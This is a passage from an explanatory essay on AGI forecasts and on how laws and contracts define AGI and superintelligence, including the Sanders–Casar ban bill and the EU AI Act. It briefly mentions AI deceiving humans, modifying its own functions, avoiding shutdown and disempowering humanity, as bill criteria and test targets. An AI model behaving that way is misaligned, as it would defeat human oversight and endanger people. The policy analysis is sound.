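Later events support Yudkowsky on the main point. Developers passed the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human upbringing in 2022 without producing AGI by most definitions. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times less than the 10³⁰ FLOP required in the one-second version of the calculation, and better algorithms make up only part of the difference. Yet models trained on roughly this scale already write long programs and prove new theorems.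 The useful range of training compute lies between one lifetime and most of the other anchors, where comparisons with the brain are of little help.

Cotra's forecast has not strictly failed, since economic growth has shown nothing like a second Industrial Revolution, but 2050 now looks late for a median. In November 2026 Cotra, who had moved to METR, wrote in a comment that Zvi quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research by AI. This milestone is much weaker than transformative AI, but it is a step towards the automated research she had in mind in 2022.

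### The claims that AGI had arrived

At OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester recounts.

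OpenAI itself was more careful and made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Brockman also acknowledged that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined had not come.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) separates what Astra had done from what other models had done. The distinction matters because a company's models may be able to do everything between them without any one model being able to. For example, OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra had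 only formalised and checked it.

Astra did best on tests with clear rules. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems and almost completed ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves. If AGI meant passing these tests, Astra would qualify. But ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

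Astra did less well on ordinary office work, which matters more for OpenAI's definition because that definition is based on economically valuable work. It also matters for the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's test, which requires machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (realistic professional tasks) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating multi-step processes). Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't say exactly how far this is from human performance. But a system that fails at more than half of the processes it is asked to automate has not shown that it can do most people's jobs.

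There was not enough evidence to judge several other tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This test may no longer distinguish between systems, because the designers of a neural network can rarely explain its outputs in detail. Other tests on the list need a robot. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra would probably have failed, given how badly language models handled dishes in later robot tests.

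The list also includes ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet, in which success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and points out that Marcus had also helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The first objection is partly fair, since almost no one can make a Nobel-level discovery. But Hassabis would also require achievements of that kind, so Marcus is not alone in setting such a strict standard.

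The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026). Forrester called Astra an early, barely competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, while conceding that its learning lasts only for one session and its collaboration is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues count lasting memory as a tenth of their score, so the memory limitation that Forrester accepts would keep Astra from getting full marks.

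Other researchers had judged much older models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told him that a truly intelligent system should be much more compact and learn from far less text. AGI is several years old by Agüera y Arcas's definition, but no large language model so far comes close to meeting Bach's.

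The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that the ambiguity in definitions of AGI grows as AGI gets nearer. Suppose AI will satisfy a loose definition in 2027 and a strict one in 2033. In 2000, these dates were 27 and 33 years away, and the difference hardly mattered compared with the other uncertainties. In 2026, they are one year and seven years away. Definitions that were good enough for deciding whether to take AGI seriously are therefore too vague for deciding whether it has arrived, or what a company should do next year.

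### When forecasters mean the same thing

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. Even people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The AI Futures Project's milestone, for example, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This is at least as demanding as the milestone used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is beating 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations. Yet Lifland and colleagues put the chance of the first milestone before 2028 at 35–65%, while the panel's experts gave theirs only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The panel's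 added conditions about cost and agreement could explain a few years of this difference, but not most of it.

Timing explains some of the rest. The panel answered in April and May 2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

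The group mostly extrapolated from trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and how much staff say AI speeds up their work, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These trends are not independent, since several describe the same company over the same few months. The group's own model had also just predicted poorly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. That error is a reason to forecast earlier dates, but also to trust the corrected model less.

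Zvi accepts METR's estimate but disagrees with the conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates.

Forecasters disagree more deeply about what benchmark scores mean. Two people can expect the same scores and still give different dates for AGI if one thinks the scores are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has long expected AGI to take decades, and in a November 2026 debate he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

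Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence for this view. Benchmarks will tend to overstate AI's abilities because tasks with an automatic pass or fail are easier to include than messy work. OpenAI's internal figures show that the length of real tasks its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less and is the subject of METR's estimate of faster progress. That estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmarks. The two sides' best evidence therefore comes from different companies and different kinds of measurement.

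Past accuracy somewhat favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But these predictions cover benchmarks and products over a year or two, so someone who got them wrong could still be right that the last few abilities will take decades.

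Forecasts also change when the definition stays the same. In 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and by mid-2026 it was November 2030. FutureSearch tracked individual forecasters under a single definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. These reversals suggest that even careful forecasters react to a few months of news.

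Some of these forecasts should be testable by the end of 2027. If AI companies still need their human researchers then, and haven't deliberately slowed down, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have been wrong. If they no longer need them, a median forecast of 2050 for automating office work will be very hard to defend under any definition of AGI.

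## How AGI and superintelligence are defined in law and policy

Forecasters can each define AGI differently, but a legal definition determines which models a company may train and who can go to prison for training them. In September 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Within a week, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

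### Four ways to name the target

Lawmakers can define AI systems by comparing them with people, listing dangerous things they can do, counting the computing operations used to train them, or applying a label to a broad class of software. The table applies one real text of each kind to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to an email spam filter.

| What the rule looks at | Text | GPT-6 Astra | Spam filter |
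|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to people | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: AI that exceeds people in most domains | Open to dispute | Not covered |
| Dangerous capability | The same bill's list of "precursor" traits | Very probably covered | Not covered |
| Training computation | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly covered | Not covered |
| A label | Executive Order 14434: "Super Intelligence" | Covered | Covered |

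Astra is a good test case because OpenAI released it on the day the ban was announced (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) and the company's president suggested that it might be AGI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee, and they will lapse if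 Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Sanders and Casar's descriptions of their bill differ on whether a superintelligent system must surpass people or only match them. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued on 3 September before the bill was introduced, defines superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of areas. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

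"Exceeds" is the right word for the bill as introduced. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other news organisations, used that word, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the House version as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. The sponsors may not have intended a change, since a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September already referred to AI that would surpass human intelligence.

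The choice of word could decide whether a system is legal. If a system is better than people in four of ten domains, equal in three and worse in three, the earlier wording would ban it because it matches or exceeds people in seven. The later wording would not, because it exceeds them in only four. The earlier wording is also very close to Google DeepMind's 2025 definition of AGI, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, so its ban on superintelligence would have banned AGI.

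Even the later wording is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. A system slightly better than people in six domains out of ten would be a superintelligence under the bill.

The sponsors' wording also doesn't specify which people and which domains count, so OpenAI's lawyers and the government's could both support their case with real test scores. Astra may already qualify if it is compared with an average adult and most of the domains involve written work. But its 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step office processes suggests that it doesn't qualify if the comparison is with trained professionals.

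The phrase "match or exceed" had appeared in an earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under that bill, a superintelligence must have every characteristic on a list, including the ability to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments. A chatbot that equalled people at most tasks but could not work independently through a month-long project would not count. The same confusion between matching and surpassing appears on Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, which describes the bill's test as "superhuman cognitive performance" although equalling people would be enough for that part of the definition.

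### Disempowering humanity

The Sanders–Casar bill has an alternative test that doesn't compare AI with people. A system is also a superintelligence if it "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that could seize control of military and financial networks would therefore be illegal even if it were bad at accounting and poetry. This test suits AI's uneven abilities better than a count of domains. It also requires no proof that the system wants power or has tried to get it.

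Nobody can run this test directly, so regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller experiments, such as checking whether a system can break into a simulated network or avoid being shut down. They would also have to decide what "sufficient" means, because an AI that could not overthrow a government alone might be able to do so with the help of a few generals or a hundred thousand copies of itself.

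The bill also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that there are six such characteristics, and that having any one of them would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that made it. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

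Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which states that AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

The argument is strong, but stronger for some traits than for others. If "automate" means doing the whole job of AI research, Astra may not qualify, because it only partly reconstructed a training method that it had probably read about. "Greatly accelerate" is easier to satisfy, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Deception is even easier, because a literal reading would cover GPT-4.5, a much weaker model than Astra that persuaded most judges in 2025 that it was a person.

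Casar might not regard this as a flaw. He said in the September release that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to replace humans in developing new AI, and he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The planned department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests the sponsors expect companies to repair some models rather than destroy them. But repair may be impossible for some of the traits, because a developer may not be able to remove a model's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to write fiction or play a character.

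In Britain, the *UK ASI Draft Bill* from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would similarly ban the development of superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, but as a private member's bill it has little chance of becoming law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### A secret test of capability

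The Trump administration also singles out some models by their capabilities, but does not ban them. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models.

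heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as frontier models, using a secret benchmark. Companies in the scheme can ask in advance whether a model they are building is likely to qualify.

Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the test. But it also prevents anyone outside the programme from checking whether Astra qualifies, or whether the NSA treats competing companies alike. This matters less for a voluntary programme than for a criminal law, because people need to be able to find out what the law forbids.

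### Counting operations

The Sanders–Casar bill defines the advanced systems covered by its temporary pause as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust every year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

Developers can estimate the figure with a simple formula:

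C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four when backpropagation calculates the correction.

The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one of the models in which researchers studied addition, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 7 × 10²³ operations. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the pause would have covered a model that anyone could download in 2024. OpenAI has not published a figure for Astra, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from 2025, is fifty times the threshold, and Astra is very unlikely to fall below it.

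The great advantage of this method is that a company can apply it before training a model, because the company has to decide in advance how many chips to use and for how long. Nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists.

Training computation is a poor guide to ability, though, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, below the threshold. The department could correct for this in its annual adjustment if it lowered the threshold fast enough. Ability also depends on what happens after training. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software than with the organisers', although its training computation was the same.

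Lawmakers also disagree on the threshold for training compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets it at 10²⁶ operations, as does California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the Sanders–Casar threshold but below the one in the other bill and the California law.

### Generality without people in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" AI models and defines them without comparing them to people. A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Regulators therefore only have to look at what a model can do, and do not have to settle the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun over whether human intelligence is general.

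The terms "significant" and "wide" are vague, so in 2025 the European Commission added a rule of thumb. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The small Llama 3.1 easily meets this test, although hardly anyone would call it AGI. Its developer mainly has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

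Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because models are compared with other models, the standard rises as the technology improves. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An accompanying code of practice lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

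Under European law, generality determines which models are regulated, computation determines which need closer attention, and dangerous capabilities determine what to test for. OpenAI's duties for Astra would be the same whether or not it called the model AGI. The EU's approach works partly because it requires relatively little of companies. A company that only has to do more testing has less reason to dispute a rough threshold than one that would have to stop work.

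### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order cites the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities" as the reason for the change, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump had given another reason at the United Nations a week earlier, when he complained that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake.

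The executive branch's new term, "super intelligence", covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" did. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the clause, which borrows the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, used the same section to define "AI". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spam filter therefore counts as a super intelligence, because it predicts which messages are junk.

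Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order doesn't change the wording of existing statutes, regulations and contracts, or which technologies the law covers. The order could still cause trouble for companies if federal documents stop using the same terms as state laws and industry standards.

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and to consider whether it should extend or replace the existing definition of AI. He was to send the proposal to the president, and the order did not require anyone to publish it. The White House does not appear to have released one by early December. Only Congress could write the definition into the statute.

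The shared word has already caused misunderstanding. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump's promise to the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied the next day that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Trump was apparently talking about AI in general, and Casar about machines that surpass people. If the bill passed, a federal agency could end up promoting Super Intelligence while helping to enforce a ban on artificial superintelligence. The order wouldn't weaken the ban, because the order's definition does not apply where a law provides another.

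### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

Private definitions of AGI can also have consequences. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project whose values it shares comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

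Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 does not show that this condition has been met, because minimal AGI requires less than the charter's AGI and the forecast is not about any particular project. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values. The promise has so many undefined terms that it is very hard to hold the company to it.

Large sums depended on how AGI was defined in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI stood to gain from that decision, because Microsoft would then have had no right to the most valuable models. In 2023, the two companies reportedly adopted a test of $100 billion in profit, a poor measure of intelligence but one that accountants could check.

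In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

Although both companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to make a definition of AGI work, they removed most of that dependence in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, however far its technology advances. So when OpenAI's president suggested in September that Astra might be the first AGI, this no longer affected when those payments would end.

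### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hinton was among the signatories. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a bill that would halt the construction of data centres, quotes the statement as one of the warnings it gives as reasons to act.

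The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and much harder to meet than the test in the Sanders–Casar bill. A system slightly better than an average person at most things would be illegal under the bill but not yet superintelligent by the statement's description, so someone could consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill.

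The statement doesn't explain how to recognise a project that would lead to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reads it as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, at least under present conditions. He adds that many of the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

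This is a fair reply to critics who think the statement would stop all AI research, but people can still disagree about how large the chance is. Even forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, so two regulators could look at the same training run and reach opposite conclusions. That is tolerable in a statement of aims, which signatories can support without agreeing on dates, but a law would need a criterion that an inspector could check.

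### Should laws compare machines with people?

Definitions that compare AI with people have the advantage that voters and legislators understand them. Most people can form an opinion about a machine that outthinks them, which very few can do about a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Comparing AI with people also has some connection with what people fear. If an AI is better than its supervisors at planning, persuasion and programming, they may be unable to notice or correct what it does wrong. Employers have a reason to replace workers once AI does the same work better or more cheaply, so OpenAI's definition is a reasonable guide to job losses. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, praises the bill for directing tests towards loss of control and scheming. A comparison with people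 also doesn't go out of date when someone finds a more efficient way to train a network.

A vague definition can still be workable, because courts already apply standards based on human ability. In patent law, an invention must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. This person is hypothetical, but judges hear experts, and their decisions make the standard clearer over time. The same could happen with AI. Criminal laws need to be more precise, however, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A researcher facing 20 years in prison could reasonably ask which domains count and which humans the AI is compared with.

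Comparing AI with humans may also come too late to prevent harm. If AI's abilities remain uneven, a system could learn to disable a power grid while it was still worse than people in most domains. A rule limited to systems that outperform people in most domains would not cover it, which is why the Sanders–Casar bill needs its disempowerment test and its list of precursors. Even for a system with human-like abilities, a ban on development has to apply before training ends, when nobody can measure how the finished system compares with people.

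It makes more sense for a law to explain its purpose by comparing AI with humans and to use something measurable to decide when it applies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closer to this approach. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations identifies the advanced systems whose developers must disclose information, and its definition of superintelligence describes what the government should watch for. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations would not be covered, so the law would need regular updates to the threshold and a way to add smaller models, as in the EU.

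Companies can also influence the result of a comparison with people more easily than they can hide a warehouse full of chips, because they know their models best and can choose the software, the instructions and the tests. Developers now have commercial reasons to announce that AGI has arrived, but a law that banned machines for matching people would give them a strong reason to look for what their models still couldn't do. OpenAI, for example, could give regulators the lower of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores while advertising the higher one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly closes this loophole by including AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, as did the first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill.
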